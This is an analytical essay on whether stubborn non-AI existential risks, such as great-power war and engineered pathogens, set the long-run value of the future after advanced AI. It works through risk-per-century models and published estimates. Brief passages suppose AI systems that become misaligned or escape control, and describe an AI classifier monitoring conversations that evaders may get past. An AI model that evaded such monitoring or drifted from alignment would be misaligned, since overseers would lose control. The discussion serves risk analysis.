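# Non-AI existential risks after advanced AI: whether they decide the long-run value of the future

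## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

If civilisation survives the arrival of advanced AI, and AI then removes many of today's dangers, the dangers that AI cannot remove will determine how long civilisation lasts and how valuable its future is. Many of those dangers, such as a war between great powers or an engineered pathogen, do not come from AI.

Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. One premise of the argument is that the arrival of advanced AI goes well and leaves the world with aligned AI, which reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. The argument is about the period after that, which could be much longer, whereas much of the writing on AI and existential risk is about how to reach that point.

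### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what civilisation could have become. Existential risk is the chance of one. This definition follows one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2013. Permanence separates these events from other disasters. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that Covid-19 was not an existential catastrophe, although by his figure it may have killed more than 25 million people. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow would be one, even if nobody died in its rise to power.

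Per-century risk (r) is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given century, if none has happened before. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) contrasts it with cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a long period. If r stays constant, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At an r of 1 percent, civilisation has a 99 percent chance of getting through the next century but only about a 37 percent chance of getting through the next hundred centuries.

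In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes dangers that recur every century from those that do not. The recurring kind, called state risks, accumulate for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Asteroids are the standard example. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes that, unless someone deflects the asteroid, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Humans create state risks too. Bostrom argues that the cumulative chance of a thermonuclear war keeps growing while rival countries have no authority above them.

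A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, arises once, when passing from one condition to another. He compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thinks creating superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, might be a transition risk if it happened fast. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the change took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

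A large transition risk can therefore leave later centuries quite safe, while a small state risk keeps recurring. Human-made risks can be state risks too. Bostrom counts nuclear war as one, and the danger from engineered pathogens would plausibly last as long as people could make them. The EA Forum entry is therefore too quick to infer that most existential risk today comes from transitions on the grounds that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones. Dangers like nuclear war and engineered pathogens would remain after AI arrived unless something removed them.

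Residual risk is the risk per century, from all sources, that remains once advanced AI is in wide use. Non-AI risk is the risk of a catastrophe that is not caused by an AI system pursuing its own aims.

### How large the risks looked in 2020

The best-known estimates are in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his personal judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years.

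| Source of catastrophe | Ord's 2020 estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, including dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural hazards such as asteroid impacts | negligible beside the rest |
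| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

The entries other than AI add up to about 9 percent, which is far from trivial even on a list that AI dominates. More than half of that comes from the two rows for "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks, where there is no single well-described danger to study.

Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude and thought each could easily be three times higher or lower. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, forum writer MichaelA doubts that anyone can know even the order of magnitude for most of these dangers. That seems fair, because the low figure for natural hazards rests partly on humanity's long record of surviving them, and no such record exists for engineered pandemics or AI.

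MichaelA also finds it unclear what "unaligned AI" covers in Ord's table. It might include only AI systems that seize power for themselves. It might also include a power-hungry group directing an obedient AI, or an AI system that upsets the nuclear balance without having any aims. The last two are non-AI risks under the definition above, because the AI system doesn't pursue aims of its own. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate may therefore include some non-AI risk.

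As of February 2024 Ord had not replaced the figures. In a talk that month Ord restated his numbers for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and said only which way each had moved:

- Climate risk was down. The world had moved off the worst emissions path, and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
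- Nuclear risk was up, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with the last US–Russian arms treaty close to expiry and with the field's largest funder gone.
- Pandemics and AI had each changed a great deal, with no clear direction overall.

Ord adds that cuts in emissions made the climate risk smaller, whereas the narrower temperature range is evidence that the risk had been smaller all along. The table is best read as a historical starting point, because it predates ChatGPT and describes the century in which AI arrives, while the argument is about the centuries after that.

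### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI arrives, and civilisation gets through its arrival without an existential catastrophe.
2. AI then lowers some existential risks a great deal.
3. AI lowers certain non-AI risks much less.
4. The risk from AI itself falls below those stubborn non-AI risks, and stays below them.
5. The value of the future depends heavily on how long civilisation lasts, and so on residual risk.
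6. Therefore the stubborn non-AI risks largely determine how valuable the future is.

Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, a hundredth as large. This ranking could reverse after AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that its arrival goes well, the risk from AI then drops to 1 in 100,000 per century, and AI only halves the risk of nuclear war. The risk from nuclear war would then be 1 in 2,000, fifty times the risk from AI.

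Bostrom gives the usual argument for the second premise. He argues that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, either through countermeasures or by spreading civilisation into space. It would also make fewer mistakes than people do, which lowers the risk of accidents with new technology. He is more guarded about the risks from war and arms races, which he says it would also eliminate, at least in scenarios where it forms a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival anywhere in the world. The third premise could therefore still hold, since a world with many powerful AI systems under many governments might still have wars. David Bernard makes a similar point in a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He writes that great-power war may be harder for AI to prevent than natural disasters are,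 and that AI could make things worse by speeding up arms races.

The fourth premise makes the strongest assumption, that AI itself will not be the largest remaining danger. It is much easier to accept that AI will lower some risks less than others, since some danger will always be the largest one left. According to the Rethink Priorities report, the premise holds only if aligned AI can stop misaligned systems that someone builds later and also stays aligned indefinitely. The minefield comparison helps only if there is a single field to cross. If each new generation of AI systems brings another chance of losing control, the risk from AI will keep returning and could remain the largest.

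The fifth premise is about value, so people who agree on every fact about risk can still reject it. A long future is good only if the lives in it are good on the whole. Rethink Priorities includes animals and digital minds (minds that run on computers) among the lives that could make the future good or bad overall. Much of the premise's support also comes from a moral view that adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, with little or no discount for people born later. Thorstad adopts such a view in his models because it is the most favourable to his opponents.

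### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

The argument concludes that residual non-AI risk determines how valuable the future is. This is a claim about the world, and it does not follow that work on non-AI risks is the best use of effort now.

A risk can limit the long-run value of the future without being a priority today. If humanity never leaves the Earth, the slowly brightening Sun will end its history in roughly a billion years, unless something else does so first. That limits the value of an Earth-bound future, but hardly anyone thinks it should shape this year's research budget. The problem is remote, we can do almost nothing about it yet, and later generations will be far better placed to deal with it.

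To get from the claim to the advice, one needs several further premises:

- People can lower the stubborn risks by acting now.
- The effect of what they do will outlast the arrival of advanced AI.
- Later generations, with AI to help them, could not do the same work much more cheaply.
- Others are not already doing most of it.
- An hour or a dollar spent this way achieves more than it would if spent on getting safely through the arrival of AI.

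Ord's table cannot settle any of this because, as MichaelA observes, its estimates are mainly evidence of each problem's scale and hardly bear on how tractable or neglected the problem is. Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risk in distant centuries, which is directly relevant to whether any effect would last.

The comparison with AI safety work is the hardest of these to judge. In a simple model, the expected value of the future is p × V, where p is the chance of getting through the arrival of AI and V is the expected value of what comes after. The stubborn risks determine V. AI safety work raises p, and therefore p × V. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 10, as Ord estimated, then p is 0.9, and eliminating that risk would raise the expected value of the future by one ninth. A lasting improvement in V could be worth more or less than that, and the comparison depends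 on whether anyone knows how to bring one about.

An objection to the advice can also be mistaken for an objection to the claim about the future. For example, someone may hold that AI will deal with engineered pathogens better than people can, so present work on them is wasted. That is a reason to reject the advice, but it counts against the claim only if AI succeeds so well that pathogens no longer contribute to the residual risk at all.

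### Where the parts come from

None of the works discussed here contains the whole argument. Its parts come from different writers, who were mostly arguing for other conclusions.

Bostrom made an early argument that AI could remove other dangers in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he considered whether nanotechnology or superintelligence should come first. If nanotechnology comes first, people face its dangers and then, if they survive, those of superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, it can help with nanotechnology, so people face only the dangers of superintelligence. He concluded that the world should build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. By 2014 he had qualified this considerably. He still thought the order mattered, but the date might not, and a later date would leave more time to learn how to control such a system.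 He thought that waiting would add little risk, because a world whose technology stayed at its current level would be very unlikely to suffer an existential catastrophe within a decade.

*Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, describes an objection to that last judgement and credits it to Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation around any of them, so at least one step from a bare star to a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, something tends to stop civilisations at about this stage. It is probably not an AI that takes over and expands through space, because such an AI would be as visible as its makers. The dangers that come before AI would then be worse than Bostrom supposed. But the hard step may lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life,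 and one member of the group replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The objection gives some reason to worry about unknown dangers but very little information about any known one.

Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He says that reaching it means dealing with present dangers and also building, over decades, the norms, treaties and institutions that would keep new ones under control. The claim that risk will fall that far is known as the time of perils hypothesis, and it is disputed. The Rethink Priorities report breaks one version of the hypothesis, in which aligned AI makes every existential risk very low, into 18 premises. The report comes closest to setting out the argument about stubborn risks in full, although it examines almost the opposite claim. The argument about stubborn risks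 concerns the case in which aligned AI makes some existential risks very low but not all of them.

Thorstad introduces the concept of background risk, which is all the existential risk that a given intervention leaves untouched. He writes total per-century risk as r = b + n, where b is the risk from biological catastrophes and n is the risk from everything else. A programme against pandemics can lower b, but the people it saves remain exposed to n, and the larger n is, the less the programme achieves for the long run. He wanted to show that earlier authors had overstated the value of reducing existential risk. The same reasoning applies to AI safety if b stands for the risk from AI. However far safety work lowers b, n still limits how long the future it protects can be expected to last.

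## How do the remaining risks set the expected value of the future?

The formula p × V treats V, the expected value of what comes after the arrival of AI, as a single number without specifying how to calculate it. Philosophers who write about existential risk have a simple model for calculating V from only the risk per century and the value of each century that civilisation survives.

### A model with constant risk

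Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits the model to Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski, who wrote about it under the name Thomas Sittler. The model rests on three assumptions: every century that civilisation survives has the same value, v; the per-century risk, r, never changes; and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

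Civilisation survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. Each century it survives adds v, so the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + …

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves rV = v(1 − r), and therefore

V = v(1 − r)/r.

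The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. When r is small, the formula is very close to v/r, so halving r about doubles the value of the future. For example, lowering r from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises V from 99 centuries to 199.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, calculates that at a risk of 1 percent, half of this total comes from the first 69 centuries. The billions of years that writers on the subject often mention hardly affect the result unless r is extremely low.

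The assumption of constant risk is the easiest to doubt, and Sittler considers when it would be reasonable. If a few causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, make up most of the risk, then a civilisation that has lasted a thousand centuries has probably neutralised them, and r should fall over time. But if progress keeps producing new technologies that might be fatal, r could stay constant however well people manage the old ones. Even a limited number of such technologies could make survival unlikely. If there are 500, each carrying an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.7 percent.

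The argument about stubborn risks assumes a roughly constant r only after advanced AI is in wide use. This assumption is easier to accept than a constant risk from today onwards, but still a large simplification.

### How much each source of risk matters

Thorstad splits r into biological risk, b, and non-biological risk, n, which shows how much each source affects V. Suppose that after AI arrives, b is 0.0001 per century and n is 0.001. The total risk is 0.0011, and the future is worth about 908 centuries. Permanently halving b raises that value to about 951 centuries, while permanently halving n raises it to about 1,666.

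Eliminating biological risk would raise the value of the future, V, to only 999 centuries, because n would remain. Eliminating n would raise it to 9,999. A small permanent percentage cut in one source of risk raises V by roughly that percentage times the source's share of the total risk. Biological risk is one eleventh of the total here, so cutting it by 1 percent raises V by about 0.09 percent, while the same cut in n raises V by about 0.9 percent.

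The claim that stubborn risks determine the value of the future rests on this arithmetic. But n is a sum, and if it consisted of ten unrelated risks of 0.0001 each, halving any one of them would help exactly as much as halving b. Together, the stubborn risks would still determine the value of the future, but no single one would stand out as a priority.

### The price of biosecurity

Thorstad introduced the split to re-examine a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined the world spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years, which puts 10^16 years of life at stake, and they estimated the number of biological catastrophes per century in three ways. Even their least favourable result was a cost of $1,600 per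 year of life saved, while many governments pay tens of thousands of dollars.

Their calculation treats the million years as safe from everything else. Thorstad puts the other risks back in. Ten billion people live 10^12 years between them in a century, so that is v. If the 1 percent cut is permanent, total risk falls from r to r − 0.01b in every century, and the number of life-years gained is

10^12 × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b)).

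Since 0.01b is tiny compared with r, this is close to 10^12 × 0.01b/r^2. Thorstad then does the same calculation for a cut that lasts only this century, where the gain is 10^12 × 0.01b/r. The table gives his results in dollars per life-year.

| Biological catastrophes per century | Original estimate | Permanent cut, r = 20% | Permanent cut, r = 1% | One-century cut, r = 20% | One-century cut, r = 1% |
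|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005–0.02 | $0.125–$5.00 | $50–$200 | $0.25–$0.50 | $250–$1,000 | $13–$50 |
| 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $30–$1,500 | $60,000–$3.1 million | $3,000–$150,000 |
| 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $18–$50 | $35,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

Two entries in the first row look like mistakes. The table has $5.00, but the inputs to the original estimate give $0.50. The $13 in the last column requires a biological risk of 2 percent, although the total risk is only 1 percent. Capping the biological risk at 1 percent, as Thorstad says it should be, gives $25.

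Thorstad compares these prices with a benchmark of about $100 per life-year, which he derives from the charity evaluator GiveWell's figures for the best global health programmes. At a total risk of 20 percent, biosecurity beats that benchmark only if the cut in risk is permanent and biological risk is near the top of the range.

At a total risk of 1 percent per century, though, the permanent cut costs almost exactly what Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated per life-year. This is a coincidence. At that risk, 1/r^2 is 10,000, which is also the number of centuries in a million years. If the total risk were lower, biosecurity would be more cost-effective than they claimed. At 0.1 percent per century, with a biological risk of 0.00005, Thorstad's formula gives about $0.50 per life-year, against $50 in the original estimate.

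The recalculation therefore weakens the case for biosecurity if you expect total risk to stay high. But if you expect AI to remove most other dangers and leave pathogens behind, the same formula implies that biosecurity is highly cost-effective, provided that $250 billion can permanently reduce the risk.

### One-century and permanent reductions

Most of the difference between the columns comes from how long the cut in risk lasts. Suppose this century's risk falls by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later centuries' risk stays the same. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything after it. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which, surprisingly, does not depend on r.

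Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk adds half a century to the expected future, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. Even eliminating it adds only one century. Sittler reports Ord's explanation that there is not much future to save when risk is high and not much risk to remove when it is low.

Going from 20 percent to 10 is arguably a bigger achievement than going from 2 percent to 1, so it may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points. By that comparison, reducing risk is worth more when risk is already low. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 centuries when r is 20 percent and half a century when r is 0.2 percent.

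A permanent reduction behaves quite differently. If people cut the risk by a fraction f in every century, the gain is

(f/(1 − f)) × v/r.

The lower r is to begin with, the more this is worth. The next table applies both formulas to a 10 percent cut.

| Risk per century before the cut | Gain from a one-century cut | Gain from a permanent cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 centuries | 0.56 centuries |
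| 1% | 0.1 centuries | 11 centuries |
| 0.1% | 0.1 centuries | 111 centuries |
| 0.01% | 0.1 centuries | 1,111 centuries |

At today's supposed levels of risk, it makes little difference whether a cut in risk is permanent. In *High risk, low reward*, a reworked version of his paper, Thorstad notes that even a permanent 90 percent cut would add only 45 centuries if r started at 20 percent. In the safer world that might follow the arrival of AI, nearly all the value of a cut would depend on its being permanent.

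Whether anyone can permanently reduce the risk is a separate question. Sittler reports that Ord's candidates for a permanent reduction include stable institutions for dealing with new risks and lessons from nuclear arms control that carry over to other weapons. Thorstad questions whether an institution founded today could last, or have successors, for millions of years. At a risk of 0.1 percent per century, civilisation would last about 100,000 years on average, so the effect would not need to last for millions. But 100,000 years is still far longer than any human institution has lasted.

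Effects that fade slowly fall between the two cases. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to let persistence vary. In a simple version, a cut of f in a later century is worth fv times the chance of reaching that century. If the effect shrinks by a fraction d each century, the gains add up to roughly fv/(r + d), as long as f, r and d are small. With r at 0.1 percent, the total is 1,000 times fv if the effect doesn't fade, about 91 times fv if it fades by 1 percent per century, and about 10 times fv if it fades by 10 percent.

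The fading of an effort's effect therefore counts in the same way as risk does. A very safe future makes a present effort much more valuable only if the effort's effect fades about as slowly as the risk accumulates. Someone who hopes to make a long future longer has to show that both rates are low.

### Adding the arrival of AI

Thorstad modifies the constant-risk model by supposing that civilisation faces a high risk for a certain number of centuries and a much lower risk ever after. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the constant-risk model. The cut is worth more because it improves the chance of reaching the safe period. It is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty, because civilisation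 would then probably not reach the safe period even if it survived this century.

Thorstad does not discuss whether AI could end the dangerous period. But his formula applies if the arrival of AI is that period, and if it is short. Let p be the chance of getting through it. From here on, let n be all the non-AI risk per century that remains afterwards, including biological risk, and let a be any risk from AI that recurs every century. Leaving out the little value that civilisation produces during the transition itself, the expected value of the future is approximately

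pv/(n + a).

The argument's fourth premise holds that a is much smaller than n. In that case a drops out, leaving pv/n.

The result depends heavily on the premise. If n is 0.001, halving it almost doubles the value of the future when a is 0.00001, but adds less than 5 percent when a is 0.01. If a is that large, AI risk is itself the risk that persists, and non-AI risks matter little by comparison.

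If the premise does hold, a small percentage increase in p raises the value of the future by about as much as the same percentage cut in n. If v is one century, p is 0.9 and n is 0.001, the future is worth about 900 centuries. A 1 percent relative rise in p, from 0.9 to 0.909, adds 9 centuries, and a permanent 1 percent cut in n also adds about 9. This is true whatever the size of v or the starting level of n, so choosing between the two requires knowing how much effort each 1 percent change would take.

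Because p cannot rise above 1, if it starts at 0.9, perfect AI safety work can raise the value of the future only from 900 centuries to 1,000. The formula sets no such limit on the gains from reducing n. Each halving of n doubles the value of the future, so a tenfold reduction would raise it from 900 centuries to 9,000. Whether n can fall that far in practice, with or without help from AI, is an empirical question.

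The ceiling on p is also less restrictive for people who are more worried about AI. If p is 0.5, making the transition safe doubles the value of the future, as much as halving n would. If p is 0.2, it multiplies the value by five. The claim that the large gains lie in n therefore depends partly on the belief that civilisation will probably survive the arrival of AI.

A low n also makes AI safety more important, because the safer the world after AI is, the more we lose by failing to reach it. One percentage point of p is worth 0.01 × v/n. That is the value of 1 century when n is 1 percent, 10 centuries when n is 0.1 percent, and 100 when n is 0.01 percent. Similarly, cutting n is more valuable when p is higher, because the cut is then more likely to do any good.

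Thorstad draws a similar lesson about existential risk in general. In his models, high background risk makes reducing a given risk less valuable, although people who want to show that such work is important often argue that the world is very dangerous. Someone who expects wars and pathogens to remain a serious threat after AI arrives should, other things equal, value surviving its arrival less than someone who expects lasting peace.

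All these figures assume a single known value of n. Averaging over several possible values gives a different answer from using one best guess, because even a small chance of secure long-term survival could account for most of the average. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, treats a 5 or 10 percent chance as reasonable, which could be enough.

### When lower risk stops paying

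In the formula pv/n, the value of the future grows without limit as n approaches zero. That cannot be right if something will end civilisation anyway. For a civilisation that never leaves the Earth, the brightening Sun sets a limit. If the future can last at most T centuries, its value once AI has safely arrived is approximately

v(1 − e^(−nT))/n.

How much lowering n raises the value depends on nT, which is roughly the number of catastrophes that would strike in T centuries if civilisation could recover from each one. When nT is large, a catastrophe will almost certainly come before the deadline, and the value is close to v/n, so halving n nearly doubles it. When nT is far below 1, civilisation will probably reach the deadline, and the value is already close to vT, so lowering n adds little. The table takes T as 10,000 centuries, the million years in the biosecurity estimate.

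| n per century | nT | Value in centuries | Value after halving n | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 999 | 1,986 | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 6,321 | 7,869 | 24% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 9,516 | 9,754 | 2.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 9,950 | 9,975 | 0.25% |

Once n is below about 1 in 100,000, lowering it further adds little to the expected value of a million-year future. Raising p, the chance of reaching the future, by 1 percent still adds 1 percent to the expected value, however long the future lasts.

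If the deadline is a billion years away, further cuts in the per-century risk n keep adding expected value until n is around 1 in 10 million. Few estimates of risk are close to that low. Thorstad observes that even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years would need a per-century risk of no more than one or two in a million. A civilisation facing a risk of 0.1 percent per century would almost certainly end long before the deadline set by the Sun, so the deadline makes no practical difference for most of the range of risks that people argue about.

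### When later centuries are worth more

The other simplification that affects the result is treating v as constant, since later centuries may hold more people, or happier ones. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the first, the total becomes v(1 − r)/r^2. For small r, the total is about 2v/r^3 if value grows with the square of that number, and about 6v/r^4 if it grows with the cube.

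Space settlement could produce cubic growth. If people spread out from Earth in every direction at a steady speed, the volume they occupy and the resources within it grow with the cube of time. The expected value of the future after AI is then proportional to p/n^4, so halving n multiplies it by sixteen. A permanent 1 percent cut in n raises it by about 4 percent, while a 1 percent rise in p still raises it by 1 percent. Growth therefore makes lowering n more valuable relative to raising p, because added safety mostly adds late centuries, which are now worth more than early ones.

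It also makes the value of a one-century risk reduction depend on r, which otherwise cancels out. In *High risk, low reward*, a 10 percent cut in risk for one century under cubic growth is worth 60.5 times the value of the present century when r is 20 percent, and about 75 million times when r is 0.2 percent.

Thorstad gives several reasons for caution about such figures. A population would need a strong and lasting drive to expand to keep settling in all directions for many centuries. The gains shrink if expansion begins late. Steady exponential growth, which would give even larger totals, is less plausible than continued settlement. At 2.1 percent growth a year, output per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

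The value of each century might also shrink over time. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which world fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born, even without any catastrophe. Extra centuries would then have almost no people, and making civilisation last longer would add very little value. If each century were worth half the one before, the whole future could never be worth more than one present century, however low r became. The case for lowering residual risk therefore depends on the population staying large, or on other beings, such as digital minds, replacing the missing people.

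#### Tarsney's settlement model

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, works out the cubic case with astronomical data. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. The money could provide about 10,000 years of healthy life through public health programmes in poor countries, or slightly raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years through work on existential risk.

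To estimate how slightly, he supposes that all of humanity's labour over that period could raise the chance by one percentage point, and calculates the share of that labour that $1 million buys. This gives an increase in the chance of 2 × 10^−14. He considers this figure almost certainly far too low, and uses it to make the case for longtermism harder to establish. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should mainly decide what people do now.

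After the thousand years, settlers leave Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star they reach supports 300 million people on average, and Earth keeps producing about as much value as it does today. Tarsney multiplies the value at each moment until the last stars burn out by the chance that no event has yet cancelled the benefit of the original $1 million, then adds up the results. He also runs a version in which humanity stays on Earth for at most 500 million years. The table gives the value of the work on existential risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

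| Risk per year | With space settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10^−4 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 10^−5 | 33,200 | 0.001 |
| 10^−6 | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 10^−7 | 1.5 billion | 0.1 |
| 10^−8 | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |
| 10^−9 | 4.4 × 10^16 | 4.7 |
| 10^−10 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 5.9 |

With settlement, a tenfold fall in risk from 10^−4 to 10^−5 multiplies the value by ten thousand, as the fourth power implies. Between 10^−6 and 10^−7 the gain is only about thirtyfold, because the settlers have by then filled the Milky Way and are crossing much emptier space. In the Earth-only version, each tenfold fall in risk brings a tenfold gain until the 500-million-year limit starts to restrict it, at around 10^−9. Eliminating the risk would raise the value only to 6.

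In the settlement version, work on existential risk is worth more than the health programmes if the risk is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3 percent per century. In the Earth-only version, the risk has to be below 0.000000012 per year, or about one in a million per century. A residual risk of 0.1 percent per century, as in the examples above, is about 10^−5 per year. At that level, work on existential risk is worth 33,200 times as much as the health programmes in the settlement version, but only about a thousandth as much in the Earth-only version.

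Both thresholds depend on an assumption about how much safety $1 million buys. If $1 million bought a 1 in 10 billion improvement in safety, and the Solar System came to support a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the Earth-only threshold would rise to 0.006 per year. That is about 45 percent per century, and even pessimists might expect civilisation to stay below it.

The threshold also depends on the speed of settlement. Thorstad reruns the model assuming that a colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers and that the next star is five light-years away. Expansion is then twenty times slower, and the threshold falls to 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.145 percent per century. That is only about nine times lower, because the total varies with the cube of the speed but with the inverse fourth power of the risk.

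Unlike most estimates of existential risk, Tarsney's also includes the chance that others would replace humanity if it died out. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or a civilisation from elsewhere might settle the empty region. Humanity's survival would then make less difference to how much value the region held. Tarsney thinks such replacements come no more often than once in a million years, which is 0.01 percent per century. If the true rate were close to that, reducing residual risk much below 0.01 percent would have limited benefit, because another species or civilisation would eventually replace the value that a catastrophe destroyed.

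## Could advanced AI bring other risks close to zero?

The argument about stubborn risks holds only if the non-AI risk per century after advanced AI arrives (n) stays well above the recurring risk from AI itself (a). The argument would lose most of its practical importance if AI brought n close to zero, and it would fail if a stayed above n.

In its report on the time of perils, Rethink Priorities discusses five conditions that aligned AI may have to meet to make the world safe and keep it safe:

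- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI that someone builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Bad actors never control it.
- No unknown risks remain.

If aligned AI can't solve the other risks, n stays high, in line with the argument. But if misaligned systems keep appearing, or aligned systems gradually become misaligned, then a stays high.

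### How AI could lower other risks

AI could help people find dangers earlier and respond to them better. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives examples from biology. Screening systems could stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses, AI surveillance could detect an outbreak while it was still small enough to contain, and contact-tracing apps could give users personalised advice. Similar tools could track asteroids or warn of volcanic eruptions. This kind of defence needs little political cooperation, because one country can pay for a telescope survey or a vaccine programme without other countries' consent.

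Better defence would not remove every natural danger. Rethink Priorities points out that AI might be able to predict supervolcanic eruptions, gamma-ray bursts and solar flares, or soften their effects, but not prevent them. That could still be enough to bring the existential risk from these events close to zero, provided civilisation recovered afterwards.

Weapons are harder to defend against than natural hazards because attackers can adapt. According to Rethink Priorities, the world could become safe from engineered pathogens in two ways. Technology might favour defence, or at least not favour attack. If it does favour attack, AI would have to stop people from using the weapons. The report finds no evidence that would settle which side technology will favour.

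To stop people from using such weapons, someone has to monitor them and enforce a ban. Forethought argues that AI could make this easier. Governments sometimes reject an agreement that would suit all of them because none can check whether the others are complying. An AI inspector could examine a secret site and report only whether the site broke the rules. AI could also watch for people building very destructive weapons without showing human officials everything else those people do. This kind of monitoring could cover nuclear weapons, pathogens, secret AI projects and weapons not yet invented.

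It is also the most politically demanding way to lower risk. Every country able to build the weapon would have to admit the monitors, and someone would need the power to act on their findings. Rethink Priorities warns that the necessary surveillance might be politically untenable.

AI companies already use AI to monitor their users. Anthropic, for example, has its model Claude judge whether a conversation may involve harmful activity immediately after it responds. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that this check catches 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive system flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, a billion harmless conversations would produce ten million false alarms. AI can review those alarms much more cheaply than people can,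 but a state that used force in response to them would need far greater accuracy. Anthropic acknowledges that people who try to evade the check may succeed.

AI could also reduce the risk of war by improving forecasting and negotiation. Forethought suggests that rival governments might come to share expectations if they trusted the same forecasting system. AI negotiators could search far more possible agreements than diplomats can, and could use each side's private information without revealing it to the other. Leaders would still have to want an agreement and trust the system that proposed it.

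These tools would help most with wars that begin in error, for example when both sides expect to win quickly. They would help less when a government fears that its rival will soon be much stronger and will then break any promise it makes now. Rapid progress in AI could make that fear more common. An agreement that AI could enforce might remove that fear, but Forethought warns that tools for making binding commitments could also set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or bind humanity to choices it made before it was wise enough to make them.

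### Keeping a risk low

Much of Forethought's case is about timing. AI progress may be so fast that developing a defensive tool a few months sooner could put it into use before the threat it is meant to counter arrives. That would help civilisation get through the arrival of AI, and so raise p in the model. Lowering n is harder, because the protection has to last for thousands of centuries.

The most detailed case that protection could last so long is in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in means fixing values, institutions or a distribution of power so firmly that they last indefinitely. Human institutions tend to change because their members die, successors interpret the rules differently, and rivals overthrow them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AI systems could avoid all three problems:

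1. Computers can store a detailed description of the institution's goals in many places and correct any copy that develops an error.
2. The institution can keep copies of the AI systems that first understood those goals and consult them when a new situation arises.
3. AI systems do not age, and many of them can check one another's work.
4. If the institution is more powerful than any rival, and has backups spread widely enough, neither an attack nor a natural disaster is likely to destroy it.

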